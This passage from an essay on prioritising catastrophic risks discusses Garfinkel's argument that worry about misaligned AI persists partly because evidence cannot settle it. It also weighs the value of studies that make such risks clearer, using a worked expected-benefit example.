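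Suppose people think each of ten possible catastrophes is 10% likely, and good evidence is available for five of them. The evidence will usually come close to ruling out four or five and occasionally confirm one. The other five will still be at 10% and will make up most of the list of serious worries. Climate researchers have tested models and a long temperature record, while the case for a disaster from misaligned AI relies much more on analogies and abstract arguments. The worry about AI may therefore persist partly because nobody can settle the question.

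Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the worry irrational. A danger that nobody can rule out deserves more concern than one that scientists have nearly ruled out. A danger can also be conspicuous even if it is hard to analyse. Misaligned AI was on front pages throughout the summer of 2026, and experts still disagree enormously about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

Garfinkel's point also changes the case for making illegible problems legible. Dai hopes that leaders will take such problems seriously once they understand them, but if Garfinkel is right, a clearer view would more often show that a problem was smaller than people feared. That would be useful too. Suppose the 50 units of harm from Risk B stand for a 10% chance of 500 units and a 90% chance of none. If a study could show which was true, the team could work on B when it was real and otherwise on A, with no harm from faster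 deployment. The team's expected benefit would rise from 3 to 6.25 if the default response to A was weak, and from 1.75 to 3.55 if it was strong, before subtracting the cost of the study. A risk that stays unclear however long people study it would offer no such gain.
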